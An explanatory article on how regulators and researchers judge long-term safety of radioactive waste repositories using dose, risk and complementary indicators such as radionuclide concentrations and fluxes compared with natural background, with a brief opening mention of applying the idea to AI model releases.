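# Safety indicators beyond radiation dose in radioactive waste disposal, and their use as a model for AI releases

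## Why repository assessments look beyond radiation dose

Safety indicators are calculated quantities that engineers and regulators use to judge whether a disposal facility for radioactive waste will be safe. The best known is radiation dose, an estimate of how much radiation a person living near the facility would receive in a year. But some of the waste stays hazardous for many thousands of years, and nobody can predict what people will eat or drink, or where they will live, over such a period. So since the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and several European research projects have proposed further indicators that depend less on guesses about future people, such as the concentration of radioactive substances in water, the amount that leaves the rock each year, and how long containers stay intact. Analysts compare these with natural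 radioactivity or with regulatory limits. The same approach might help developers decide whether to publish an AI model's parameters, since they can't reverse that decision either and have only partial measures of its consequences.

### The repository and its safety case

A deep repository is an excavation in stable rock where an operator places solid waste with no intention of retrieving it. The IAEA's 2011 safety guide *Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* gives it two functions. Containment keeps the radionuclides (unstable atoms that emit radiation) inside the disposal area, and isolation keeps them away from people and the surface.

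A repository relies on several barriers. The innermost is the waste itself, which is either spent nuclear fuel or glass that holds the residues of reprocessing. Both dissolve slowly. A container encloses the waste, and containers designed to last a very long time use copper, or copper and steel. Backfill, often clay, surrounds the container. It holds back many radionuclides and can also change the chemistry of any water that gets through. The outermost barrier is the rock, which is often hundreds of metres thick. Specialists call the rock and its deep groundwater the geosphere. They call the surface environment, where people live, the biosphere.

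For spent fuel and vitrified high-level waste, the IAEA calls for practically complete containment for several hundred to several thousand years. In that time the waste cools and most of the shorter-lived radionuclides decay in place. Afterwards the engineered barriers may degrade, and some radionuclides may enter the rock and eventually reach the surface. Nobody will be operating the facility by then, so its safety has to depend on materials and geology rather than on the operating limits and active safety systems used at a nuclear power plant. For this reason, the IAEA also requires that safety not depend unduly on any single function.

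An operator cannot test such a facility by watching it for 100,000 years, so it has to make an argument, and the name for that argument is the safety case. The NEA defined it in 2004 as a synthesis of evidence, analyses and arguments for the claim that the repository will be safe after closure, at a time when no one can rely on active control. A second IAEA guide, *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2012), lists the components:

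- the context and purpose of the case, and a strategy for achieving safety;
- a description of the waste, the facility, the rock and the surroundings;
- the safety assessment, which includes the calculation of what might happen after closure;
- an account of how the operator handles uncertainty and has improved the design from one round to the next;
- the limits that follow, for instance on which waste the facility may accept;
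- an integration of all these arguments.

The operator updates the safety case before each major decision, such as whether to build the repository, start accepting waste or close the site. The operator must also state in the case what remains unresolved. The core of the case is the assessment of radiological impact after closure, whose main result is a dose.

### From waste to dose

The calculation begins with an inventory of the radionuclides in the waste. Analysts express the quantity of each as its activity in becquerels (Bq), the number of atoms that decay per second. Each radionuclide decays at a known rate, so this part of the forecast is reliable if the inventory is accurate.

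The next quantity is the flux through the barriers, the activity that escapes from the containers and backfill each year. To calculate it, the analyst must assume when the containers fail, how fast the waste dissolves, how much of each element the groundwater can carry, and how strongly the clay retains it.

Radionuclides that escape then have to cross the rock. Permeability and pressure differences set the speed of the groundwater, and many radionuclides travel more slowly than the water because minerals hold them back. They also decay on the way. If a radionuclide takes ten half-lives to get through, only about a thousandth of it arrives, since halving ten times leaves 1/1024. The activity that arrives each year is the flux from the geosphere to the biosphere.

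Dividing this flux by the volume of water it enters each year gives a concentration, so the analyst has to choose a body of water, such as a lake, a river or a shallow aquifer with a well. To calculate a dose, the analyst must also assume a person's habits, such as how much of the water they drink and whether they irrigate crops with it or keep cattle on the pasture beside it. Each becquerel they swallow adds to their dose by an amount called the dose coefficient, which is given in sieverts per becquerel and differs between radionuclides. The sievert (Sv) is the unit of effective dose, which is absorbed radiation energy weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the tissue.

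An invented example with round numbers shows how these quantities fit together. Suppose that each year the rock releases 1 million Bq of radionuclide A, with a dose coefficient of 10⁻⁷ Sv/Bq, and 10 million Bq of radionuclide B, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁹ Sv/Bq. Measured by activity, B dominates ten to one. Multiplying each activity by its coefficient reverses the order:

A: 10⁶ Bq × 10⁻⁷ Sv/Bq = 0.1 Sv

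B: 10⁷ Bq × 10⁻⁹ Sv/Bq = 0.01 Sv

The sum, 0.11 Sv, is the radiotoxicity of one year's release, the dose that would result if someone swallowed all of it. Nobody would. If the release mixes into a small stream that carries a billion litres a year, and a person drinks two litres of that water a day (730 litres a year), then

dose = 0.11 Sv × 730 / 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸ Sv per year.

That is less than a ten-thousandth of 1 millisievert (mSv), the annual limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for members of the public from all controlled sources. If the same person instead used a well that collected the whole release in only 10 million litres of water a year, the dose would rise a hundredfold, to about 8 microsieverts, even though the waste, the containers and the rock were unchanged.

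The last step turns dose into risk. An expert group set out the method in an annex to the IAEA's *Safety indicators in different time frames* (1994). It considers several scenarios, each a possible future for the site, and adds them up:

R = γ × (P₁E₁ + P₂E₂ + …)

Here P is the probability of a scenario, E is the dose it would cause, and γ is the chance of a serious health effect per sievert. For fatal cancer the annex uses a γ of 0.05 per Sv, so if 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, about five would die of cancer as a result. In the invented example, if the stream has a probability of 0.9 and the well 0.1, the risk is about 4 in 100 million per year. More than nine tenths of that risk comes from the well, so the result depends mostly on the well's probability, which no one can measure.

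The annex explains the use of risk with a case in which someone drills into the repository a century after closure and brings up a core of high-level waste. A technician who examines the core receives a fatal dose of 12 Sv. To reduce that dose to 1 mSv, the operator would have to dilute the waste 12,000 times. A dose limit alone could lead a regulator to reject most ways of disposing of most kinds of waste, whereas a risk limit weights the accident by its probability. The group accepted that assigning such probabilities can look arbitrary. It also warned against adding together risks that fall on different people, such as the technician and a farmer who drinks milk from contaminated pasture.

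### Why the later steps weaken first

In the example, the figure of 0.11 Sv came entirely from the waste, the barriers and the rock. The later steps depended on the choice of water and person, which can be justified over a much shorter period than assumptions about the waste, barriers and rock.

The IAEA group thought it reasonable to assume that the surface would stay broadly comparable to today's for about 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. Over the following hundreds of thousands of years, it expected ice ages to come and go. Sea level could fall by up to 140 metres, and high latitudes would spend much of the time in glacial or near-glacial conditions. A river that would receive the release today may no longer exist, and the coast may have moved. Diet is even harder to predict, because physics and chemistry don't constrain it as they do groundwater. Deep rock in a tectonically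 quiet region, by contrast, should change relatively little over the same period.

An analyst can avoid speculating about future societies by fixing a reference biosphere, a standard set of surface conditions and habits, and calculating the dose as if it applied at the time in question. This also makes different repository designs easier to compare, but the resulting dose is only illustrative. Alternatively, the analyst can judge the repository on a quantity calculated before human exposure enters the assessment.

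### The IAEA's hierarchy of 1994

The expert group, which the IAEA had set up in 1991, arranged the calculation's possible stopping points in a hierarchy, from the waste upwards. Each level includes more processes than the one below it, so it is more uncertain. Each level also needs something to compare it with.

| Quantity | Compared with | Drawbacks the group listed |
|---|---|---|
| Flux through barriers | Criteria derived from engineering constraints | May not relate directly to safety; can draw attention away from the overall objective |
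| Flux from geosphere to biosphere | Flux of natural radionuclides | Hard to grasp; gives no measure of local safety; artificial radionuclides have no natural counterpart |
| Concentration in the environment | Natural radioactivity | Hard to choose a general reference level; again no counterpart for artificial radionuclides |
| Individual dose | Dose limit or natural background | Ignores how likely exposure is; hard to apply in the far future |
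| Risk | Risk limit | Hard to explain; needs probabilities for remote events |

Two further measures do not fit neatly on this ladder. One is time, such as how long a radionuclide takes to pass through a barrier. The other is the radiotoxicity of the waste while it is still in the repository, which indicates a potential hazard and does not account for any effect of the barriers.

The group took its argument for comparing repository releases with natural flows of radionuclides from the Nordic safety authorities. Changes to the sea, to the fish in it and to the people who eat them will affect natural radionuclides and comparable ones from a repository in approximately the same way, so an analyst who compares the two flows can leave much of the unknown future out of the calculation. The argument works best for large, stable receiving waters. It is of little use for assessing the effect on a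 family with a well next to the site, so the group also wanted a more local indicator.

It also proposed six qualities by which to judge any candidate. An indicator should be:

- reliable, in that it rests on established principles and applies in many situations;
- relevant to the features of the repository that matter for safety;
- simple;
- direct, meaning close to some primary property of the system, with as little computation in between as possible;
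- understandable, so that users know what it represents and how to determine it;
- practical, with data and models available.

No indicator has all six. Dose is familiar and clearly relevant, but it is a calculated quantity, very far removed from the repository's direct properties. A flux is more direct but means little to most people. The group concluded that a reasonably complete understanding may need several independent but complementary indicators, but cautioned that using too many would become unmanageable.

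The weight each indicator deserves depends on how far into the future the assessment extends. The group divided the future into three periods with only rough boundaries. Up to about 10,000 years after closure, it considered quantitative estimates reasonable, with dose and risk as the main indicators and others in support. Between 10,000 and a million years, analysts should use simplified assumptions about the surface environment and the people living there, treat the resulting doses as indicative, and rely increasingly on indicators that need less information about either. In many comparisons, the radiotoxicity of the waste falls to near or below that of the original uranium ore during this period. Beyond a million years, the group gave little credibility to any integrated assessment. At around ten million years, mountain building and continental drift make even the geology unpredictable.

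Yet the group rejected a cut-off date after which an operator could stop calculating. In a deep repository the first radionuclides may reach the surface well after 10,000 years, in which case an early cut-off would hide the peak dose. The operator should therefore go on calculating for as long as the dose is still rising, but nobody should put much trust in the result if that takes more than a million years. The group addressed this tension by arguing that by then the remaining hazard is comparable to that of natural material. This helps, but natural material is not necessarily harmless.

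The group blamed the weakness of dose mainly on the biosphere. Its most important point for the use of several indicators, made only briefly, is that there is also considerable uncertainty in predicting how radionuclides move through the barriers and the geosphere, and that this affects almost all safety indicators. In the invented example, if the rock lets through ten times as much as the release model predicts, the radiotoxicity flux is 1.1 Sv per year instead of 0.11, and the concentration, dose and risk also rise tenfold. Stopping the calculation early removes errors about wells and diets, but errors about the rock still affect every figure.

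### Complements to dose: the 2003 position

The IAEA returned to the subject in *Safety indicators for the safety assessment of radioactive waste disposal* (2003), which clarified the terms. A performance indicator measures how well one barrier, or the whole system, performs. An example is the time a radionuclide takes to cross the clay backfill. A safety indicator expresses the calculated performance in terms of overall safety, which requires a reference value that the IAEA calls a yardstick. Dose and risk are safety indicators, and any others that analysts use alongside them are complementary indicators.

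A quantity's role depends on how the analyst uses it. The flux out of the backfill helps engineers compare designs, while the flux from the rock into the biosphere can support a claim about safety when compared with the natural flux at the same boundary. A safety claim needs a reference value of this kind. The IAEA gave the example of a canister that lasts 1,000 years, which does not establish safety unless the analyst also shows how far the hazard of the waste has declined by then.

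The IAEA picked out three of the many candidate indicators as the most promising: radionuclide concentrations, radionuclide fluxes and containment times. It stressed that they complement dose and risk rather than replace them. Dose and risk relate directly to human health and to regulatory criteria, which a flux by itself does not. The case for adding the three indicators was that they leave out the most intractable part of the system, and that readers unfamiliar with sieverts may find a comparison with nature easier to follow. Concentrations and fluxes also take little extra work, since the dose calculation often already produces them as intermediate results. But they then come from the same release model as the final dose, so they can hardly serve as an independent check on that model.

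The IAEA observed that a reference biosphere and a complementary indicator are conceptually similar, because both handle the same uncertainty about the surface, and that the choice between them depends on which presents the safety case more effectively. It expected complementary indicators to help most where groundwater slowly carries radionuclides up through the rock, and less where something bypasses the rock, as the drill in the 1994 annex does, or where the operator has failed to seal the facility properly. It also declined to use them for choosing sites, because high natural radioactivity at a site would make a repository's releases look small by comparison without making them less harmful.

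The IAEA stated that there was no international consensus on how to use complementary indicators, or even on whether to use them. It had deliberately included ideas that its own experts disputed, to provoke debate. National practice also differed. Finland's regulatory guidance had just added limits on releases from the rock, while regulators in the United States had run into difficulties with criteria such as groundwater travel time and had moved to new standards based on dose and risk. In the meantime, the IAEA gave advice on how to present the indicators. It said operators should spread them through the safety case rather than confine them to a section at the end, give a range of them for each period, and state which ones they find most meaningful, so that readers can judge for themselves.

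### Later guidance

The IAEA's later standards still use dose and risk as the main measures of safety. Its safety requirements for disposal, SSR-5, require reasonable assurance that long-term doses and risks to the public will stay within the constraints used in the design. The 2012 guide quotes these requirements, including the qualification that long-term doses are estimates, to be used "as indicators for comparison with the safety criteria". Long-term dose is therefore itself only an indicator, though it is still the one used to judge compliance.

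The IAEA's 2011 guide is more specific about time. Under it, regulators may require a comparison with dose or risk limits for at least several thousand years, and for longer if dose or risk peaks later. Beyond several thousand years, reference calculations with simplified assumptions about the surface and human behaviour may be enough. Where dose estimates become very uncertain, complementary arguments "may be useful to illustrate safety", and its examples are concentrations and fluxes of natural radionuclides. The guide recommends no particular indicator and sets no reference value, and its permissive wording would leave an operator free to omit the comparison with nature.

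The NEA's *Methods for Safety Assessment of Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* (2012) covers indicators as one of seven topics, alongside scenarios, modelling and the treatment of uncertainties. The NEA also published a status report, *Indicators in the Safety Case* (2012), to make the possible uses of indicators better known and to support their further development. The NEA intended this advice mainly for developers in the early stages of a programme, before they have chosen a site, and thought it might also help regulators who want to require particular indicators in addition to dose or risk.

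Each national programme therefore chooses its own indicators. COVRA (2019), the Dutch radioactive waste organisation, published its selection for a safety case called OPERA. The analysts first drew up criteria from IAEA and NEA recommendations and from international projects. They could also draw on earlier European projects such as SPIN, which had calculated the indicators for actual repository designs.

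## Radionuclide concentrations compared with natural waters

*Testing of Safety and Performance Indicators (SPIN)* (Becker, Buhmann and colleagues, 2002) recalculated four national assessments of repositories in granite, from Spain, Germany, Switzerland and Finland, to find out which indicators were worth using alongside dose. Of seven candidates, it kept dose and two others. One of the two is the radiotoxicity concentration in biosphere water, meaning the well, river or lake water that people near the site would drink, give to livestock or use to irrigate crops.

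### The formula

The indicator multiplies the concentration c of each radionuclide in this water, in Bq/m³, by its dose coefficient D and adds up the products:

radiotoxicity concentration = c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + c₃D₃ + … (in Sv/m³)

This equals the dose an adult would receive from drinking a cubic metre of the water, which takes about 16 months at two litres a day. The coefficients come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. They include the dose received over the 50 years after intake, including the dose from decay products that form inside the body.

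In the invented example above, it comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv/m³ for the stream and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³ for the well.

To calculate a dose, an analyst replaces D with a conversion factor that also covers food chains and habits. This factor varies widely among the four assessments in SPIN. For the same concentration of iodine-129, the dose in the Swiss assessment is about 20 times that in the Finnish one, which considers only a person who drinks 500 litres a year. For neptunium-237, the ratio is about 260. Analysts who need a dose still have to model food chains and habits, and the IAEA's *The BIOMASS Methodology* (2025) updates the guidance for doing so. The concentration indicator doesn't require this modelling because D is the same for every site and way of life.

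Removing the guesswork also removes some real differences between radionuclides. In the German assessment, carbon-14 in the water causes about 50 times the dose of iodine-129 with the same radiotoxicity, because nearly all of the carbon-14 dose comes from routes other than drinking. An analyst who looked only at radiotoxicity in the water would treat the two as equal. The indicator also doesn't cover radioactive gases or radionuclides that build up in soil over centuries of irrigation.

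The calculation still includes dilution, so the result depends on the choice of water. Analysts usually assume that the release mixes with this water immediately and completely. The Finnish assessment used 100,000 cubic metres a year and the German one 8 million, so the same release would produce a concentration 80 times higher in the Finnish assessment. Becker and colleagues therefore preferred this indicator for a middle period, from several thousand to several tens of thousands of years after closure. Before that period, they thought the dose calculation was reliable enough to be the most relevant measure. After it, even the rivers and aquifers become too uncertain.

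### A reference value from German drinking water

The concentration needs a natural level for comparison. *Safety and Performance Indicators for Repositories in Salt and Clay Formations* (2008), by Wolf, Rübel and colleagues at GRS, a German institute for nuclear safety research, derives its level from the mean concentrations of ten natural radionuclides in German drinking water.

| Radionuclide | Activity (Bq/m³) | Radiotoxicity (10⁻⁶ Sv/m³) |
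|---|---|---|
| Radon-222 | 5,900 | 2.07 |
| Radium-228 | 3.0 | 2.07 |
| Radium-226 | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Lead-210 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Polonium-210 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Uranium (three isotopes) | 11.3 | 0.53 |
| Thorium (two isotopes) | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 7.7 |

Uranium, which most people would probably name first, accounts for only 7% of the total. Radium and radon dominate.

Wolf and colleagues left out potassium-40 because it does not accumulate in the body. Since radon is a chemically inert gas, they gave it no dose of its own and counted only three short-lived decay products, whose coefficients add up to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ Sv/Bq. Other publications use a coefficient ten times as high, but Wolf and colleagues chose the lower one because they wanted a strict reference value. With the higher coefficient, radon alone would contribute 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³, and the total "natural" level would more than triple,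 from 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³.

As a last step, Wolf and colleagues added a safety margin by setting each reference value at a third of the natural background, again to keep it low and make the comparison more convincing. A third of 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which they rounded down to 2 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³. A person who drank 730 litres of water at that level in a year would receive about 1.5 microsieverts.

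### A reference value from granite groundwater

Becker and colleagues wanted a value that suited the granite sites in their project. The groundwaters they found differed in radiotoxicity by more than three orders of magnitude, so they kept only the data that seemed closest to conditions around a possible repository in granite. These data came from deep and shallow wells in Finland, deep and near-surface groundwater in Switzerland, and shallow groundwater in the granite regions of the Czech Republic.

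Most of these data give the mass of an element in the water, such as micrograms of uranium per litre. To turn masses into radiotoxicity, the project proceeded in four steps:

1. Take the concentrations of uranium, thorium, potassium and rubidium, the elements that account for most natural radioactivity in rock.
2. Multiply each by the share of the radioactive isotope and by its activity per gram. A gram of uranium-238, for instance, has an activity of 12,400 Bq.
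3. Multiply the activity by a dose coefficient. For uranium and thorium, use a coefficient for the whole decay chain, the series of radionuclides into which the parent decays.
4. Average the typical values for the different groundwaters on a logarithmic scale, so that one very rich source does not swamp the rest, and add up the results.

The uranium-238 chain contributed 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³, potassium-40 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the thorium-232 and uranium-235 chains less than 10⁻⁶ each. The total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³, which corresponds to about 15 microsieverts a year for someone who drinks the water. Becker and colleagues did not calculate a range because the data were too uneven for statistics, but they thought the range was likely to extend at least a factor of ten in either direction. They intended the figure for use only within SPIN and advised against basing regulatory limits on it.

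### Where the factor of ten comes from

The two projects thus used reference values that differed by a factor of ten. The hypothetical well, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³, would be comfortably below one reference value and five times the other. Differences in the water's uranium content explain little of this gap. Granite is richer in uranium than many rocks, but the SPIN average corresponds to about 7 Bq of uranium-238 per cubic metre, compared with 5 in German tap water.

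The third step of the SPIN method affects the result much more. In old, undisturbed rock a decay chain reaches secular equilibrium, in which each member decays as fast as its parent produces it and all have the same activity. Becker and colleagues assumed that this also held in the water, although they knew that it often doesn't. Under this assumption, lead-210 and polonium-210, near the end of the uranium-238 chain, supply three quarters of the chain's radiotoxicity, so most of the SPIN value comes from two radionuclides that the project inferred from the uranium. Separate figures for each radionuclide are available for German drinking water, where lead-210 has less than a third of the activity of uranium-238 and polonium-210 has a tenth, because both bind to mineral surfaces and mostly stay in the rock. Radium-228 departs from equilibrium in the other direction, with 30 times the activity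 of its parent thorium-232, which partly offsets the shortfall.

Applying the SPIN method to the German uranium and thorium figures shows how much each choice contributes.

| Calculation | Result (Sv/m³) | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Granite groundwater, chains in equilibrium, with potassium-40 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| German drinking water, chains in equilibrium, without potassium-40 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |
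| German drinking water, separate figure for each radionuclide, with radon | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 |
| The same after margin and rounding | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 |

The margin, which is a policy choice rather than a property of the water, accounts for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Potassium-40 contributes only about 5% of the SPIN total. The equilibrium assumption appears to have a small effect here only because its errors partly cancel and because radon, which the SPIN chain coefficient excludes, offsets some of the remaining error.

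Assuming the wrong equilibrium can cause much larger errors. Wolf and colleagues also estimated the natural radiotoxicity of groundwater above the Gorleben salt dome in northern Germany, where they had measurements of only uranium and thorium. They first assumed equilibrium across the water and sediment together, and used sorption data to calculate how much of each element would be in the water. Because radium binds to sediment far less than thorium does, this gave a high radium concentration in the water and a radiotoxicity of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ Sv/m³. The result was implausible because the calculated levels of two radium isotopes were more than ten times those usually found in German groundwater. When they assumed equilibrium within the water alone, the same samples gave 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³, lower by a factor of 45.

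Direct measurements of radium, lead and polonium would remove most of this uncertainty at a given site, but they would not determine which water to measure or how large the margin should be.

### Is the natural level safe?

Both reference values support the same argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The natural level of radioactivity in water is harmless.
2. The repository would add little compared with that level.
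3. Therefore the addition would be harmless.

Some proponents of this comparison are more careful than others. In *Natural Elemental Concentrations and Fluxes*, a study funded by the Swedish nuclear regulators and others, Miller, Lind and colleagues (2002) concluded only that a release that is insignificant compared with the natural one should not be a great or priority concern. Wolf and colleagues, however, assumed that the concentrations found in drinking water are harmless, and Becker and colleagues assumed that nature in general is radiologically safe.

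The first premise has decent support for ordinary water. Under the annex *Monitoring for Indicative Dose and Analytical Performance Characteristics* of the European rules on radioactivity in drinking water, no further investigation is necessary if drinking 730 litres a year gives a dose below 0.1 mSv. This threshold corresponds to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ Sv/m³, about 18 times the total for German drinking water. The SPIN and GRS reference values are both stricter than this threshold, which is about 7 times the SPIN value and 70 times the GRS value.

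"Harmless" is still too strong a word for natural concentrations. With the risk factor in the IAEA's 1994 annex, 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert, the natural radionuclides in German tap water cause a fatal cancer risk of about 3 in 10 million per person per year. That risk is tiny, but the calculation assumes that every dose carries some risk, so an operator who relies on the same method elsewhere in the safety case can't treat natural doses as having no effect.

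The Finnish deep groundwater in the SPIN data has a median uranium concentration of 0.68 micrograms per litre and a maximum of 643. At the maximum, uranium-238 alone has an activity of about 7.9 Bq per litre. *Methods of analysis and performance characteristics*, a part of UK drinking-water law, lists the concentration at which each radionuclide by itself would give a dose of 0.1 mSv a year, which is 3.0 Bq per litre for uranium-238 and 2.8 for uranium-234. If uranium-234 is as active as uranium-238 in the water with the maximum concentration, the two together would give someone who drinks it about 0.54 mSv a year, more than five times the level that calls for investigation. If the rest of the decay chain were in equilibrium too, as the SPIN method assumes, the dose would be 14 mSv a year. The actual dose is probably well below that, since polonium and lead tend to stay in the rock, but even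 0.54 mSv exceeds the 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year that European regulators allow from a repository. Radium-226 would give 0.1 mSv a year at only 0.5 Bq per litre, which is a sixth of the concentration for uranium-238 and a hundred times the mean in German drinking water. The uranium figures cover only radiation, and uranium is also chemically toxic.

Water is not the main natural source of radiation. Becker and colleagues quote a worldwide average dose of 2.4 mSv a year from all natural sources, with extremes of up to 500 mSv from inhaled radon. The average is more than twice the 1 mSv limit for public exposure to controlled sources, so regulators do not accept a dose merely because it is similar to a natural one. Becker and colleagues likewise took their reference value for dose from regulation, and rejected a natural value because it might conflict with the regulatory one. They used natural values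 for concentration, for which the countries in the project had no repository limit.

The second premise depends on what counts as little. A repository that only just met the SPIN reference value would double the radiotoxicity of typical granite groundwater, which is not little. The argument therefore works only if the calculated concentration is far below the reference value, as it was for all four designs. The GRS reference value already includes a margin for this, so a repository that just met it would add about a quarter to the natural level in drinking water. This gives the margin a clear purpose, although it looked arbitrary as an explanation of the gap between the two values.

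Even if both premises hold, the conclusion needs a further assumption about how harm depends on dose. If harm is proportional to dose, the harm from the addition depends only on its size, not on the natural level. If radiation is harmless below some threshold, the natural level matters, because the sum of the natural dose and the addition must stay below that threshold. A small ratio of the addition to the natural dose does not establish safety in either case. The ratio seems useful mainly for giving readers a sense of scale, since the extra risk is a fraction of one they already live with. Groundwater measurements cannot determine whether readers should accept a risk from a waste operator because they accept a natural one.

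The IAEA anticipated part of this objection in 2003. It conceded that natural levels are not necessarily safe, and advised operators to address the question "Is the natural environment safe?" in the safety case. It recommended plotting how often different natural concentrations occur, both around the site and more widely, marking the drinking-water standards on the same graph, and assessing the hazard of the highest concentrations. The IAEA added that a convincing argument needs evidence that the highest natural concentrations do not harm the people who live with them, and that the repository's largest contribution would be even smaller.

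This reply is sound but demanding. The Finnish maximum shows that the evidence may be unfavourable. An operator could instead use typical water as the comparison, and the drinking-water standard would support its safety, but that standard is derived from a dose. The claim that nature is safe would then rest on the same radiation protection science as the dose calculation. The comparison with nature is still useful because it avoids the need to guess how people will live in 20,000 years.

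### Radionuclides that nature does not supply

Many of the radionuclides a repository might release occur naturally in negligible amounts or not at all. The IAEA's examples include technetium-99, iodine-129, caesium-135 and neptunium-237. SPIN considered an indicator that would divide each radionuclide's concentration by its own reference concentration and add up the ratios. A total below 1 would count as acceptable. Becker and colleagues could not calculate the indicator because natural concentrations did not exist for some of the relevant radionuclides.

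The IAEA's solution is to compare radiotoxicities, as both reference values do. One becquerel of iodine-129 then counts as much as about 2.4 becquerels of uranium-238, and the analyst can compare the total radiotoxicity from the repository with the total from natural sources. The IAEA also suggested a version for lay readers, in which the safety case would include the radiotoxicity a person would swallow from each source by drinking two litres of groundwater a day.

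The European drinking-water rules similarly divide the concentration of each radionuclide by a reference concentration, the one that would give a dose of 0.1 mSv a year, and require the ratios to add up to no more than 1. Since the reference concentrations come from dose coefficients, this test is equivalent to comparing the water's radiotoxicity concentration with a reference value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ Sv/m³. The UK list of reference concentrations also includes some artificial radionuclides, such as carbon-14 at 240 Bq per litre and plutonium-239 at 0.6 Bq per litre.

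Radiotoxicity allows different radionuclides to be compared, but using it weakens the argument from nature. People have always drunk water containing uranium and radium, but any reassurance this offers does not extend to caesium-135. Comparing them relies on dose coefficients, which specialists derive from models of the human body and revise from time to time. Radionuclides may also behave differently once they leave the water. In the German biosphere model, carbon-14 leads to about 27 times the dose of uranium-238 with the same radiotoxicity. The Nordic argument that future surface changes will affect natural and repository radionuclides in the same way therefore works for a repository's uranium but much less well for its carbon.

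### Sites with a high natural background

Suppose a repository adds 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³ to a local well, giving an extra dose of 0.7 microsieverts a year. That is an increase of about 5% at a site where the water has the median uranium concentration of Finnish deep groundwater, and 0.005% at a site where it matches the richest Finnish sample, assuming the uranium decay chain is in equilibrium. The second site looks a thousand times better, but the repository does the same harm at both if harm is proportional to dose. If harm begins only above a threshold, the second site is the worse choice because its residents are already closer to that threshold.

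This is why the IAEA refused to let these indicators guide the choice of a site. It also proposed a wider comparison, starting with the catchment around the repository, typically some hundreds of square kilometres, because local people regard that area as their own. The operator should then show where the catchment lies within the national or worldwide range, so that readers can see whether its background is unusual. The data for such comparisons have improved. The IAEA's *Natural Activity Concentrations and Fluxes as Indicators for the Safety Assessment* (2005) reports on a research project in which countries from around the world mapped natural radionuclides on local, regional and global scales.

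Even if that use of the measure is ruled out, an operator at a high-background site could still quote the flattering percentage. A fixed reference value corrects the measure itself. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁶ Sv/m³, the same release would be judged the same way at both Finnish wells. Becker and colleagues expected operators to use a general value like this together with a local one, which shows how far the repository would change conditions at its own site. A regulator who wants to compare sites would have to rely on the general value, and would first have to decide on the margin.

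## Radiotoxicity flux compared with natural releases from rock

The other indicator that Becker and colleagues kept alongside dose is the radiotoxicity flux from the geosphere, which is the radiotoxicity that passes from the rock into the surface environment each year. They preferred it for the period starting some tens of thousands of years after closure.

### The formula

The formula is the same as for concentration, except that s, the activity of each radionuclide that leaves the rock in a year (in Bq), replaces c:

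radiotoxicity flux = s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + s₃D₃ + … (in Sv per year)

In the invented example, the flux is 0.11 Sv per year whether the release enters the stream or the well, because it doesn't depend on the volume of water or on anyone's habits. Becker and colleagues rated seven safety indicators against a list of requirements and criteria, and only this indicator satisfied them all.

The drawback is that flux is less closely linked to health. The same flux gave doses that differed a hundredfold between the stream and the well. Similarly, the Spanish and German assessments in SPIN both reached a peak flux of 1.6 Sv per year, but the Spanish one mixed the release into 1 million cubic metres of water a year and the German one into 8 million, so the Spanish water was eight times as radiotoxic.

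### How to infer a natural flux

A geologist can sample water and measure the uranium in it, but no instrument can measure how much uranium leaves 200 square kilometres of rock in a year. The IAEA explained in 2003 that analysts have to calculate natural fluxes from two kinds of data, the concentration of an element and the rate of the process that moves it. For groundwater:

natural flux = concentration in the water × volume of water that reaches the surface each year

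To calculate the flux from erosion, the analyst multiplies the concentration in the rock by the rock's density, the thickness removed each year and the area. Weathering is the part of erosion that breaks the rock down, physically into grains or chemically into dissolved material.

The rates are much less certain than the concentrations. Miller and colleagues found that the average uranium content of common rocks varies by less than a factor of ten, from 0.6 milligrams per kilogram in sandstone to 4.9 in granite. How easily potential host rocks conduct water varies by about four orders of magnitude. For deep crystalline rock, Miller and colleagues quote groundwater flows from 0.0003 to 32 litres per square metre per year. They advised readers to treat all the fluxes in the study as order-of-magnitude estimates.

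Miller and colleagues used rainfall to estimate how much groundwater reaches the surface. One of their model settings is an inland pluton, a body of granite or similar rock that solidified underground, covering 490 square kilometres. In a temperate climate like London's, it receives 600 millimetres of rain a year. They assumed that 5% of the rain sinks into the groundwater and that half of this returns to the surface within the pluton, while the rest joins a deeper regional flow. That gives 7.4 million cubic metres a year returning to the surface. Worldwide, an average of 10 to 12% of rain reaches the groundwater, but granite lets in less water than most sedimentary rocks. The study repeated the calculation for 16 elements, three geological settings and five climates.

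Analysts can also estimate natural releases from rivers, because a river collects whatever leaves its basin by any process. The IAEA suggested attributing the dissolved load to groundwater and the suspended load to erosion. It also warned that elements pass between water and sediment on the way, and that farming, mining and dams have altered the loads of most rivers.

The river used for comparison must also match the size of the site. Miller and colleagues calculated a typical small river from five real ones, with basins of 530 to 44,000 square kilometres, and took the average flow of 8 cubic kilometres a year as representative of their model settings. That flow is about 27 times the rain that falls on the pluton. The river carries 1,900 kilograms of dissolved uranium a year, about a thousand times what groundwater brings to the pluton's surface. An operator who compared releases from a site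 of that size with this river would make almost any repository look negligible.

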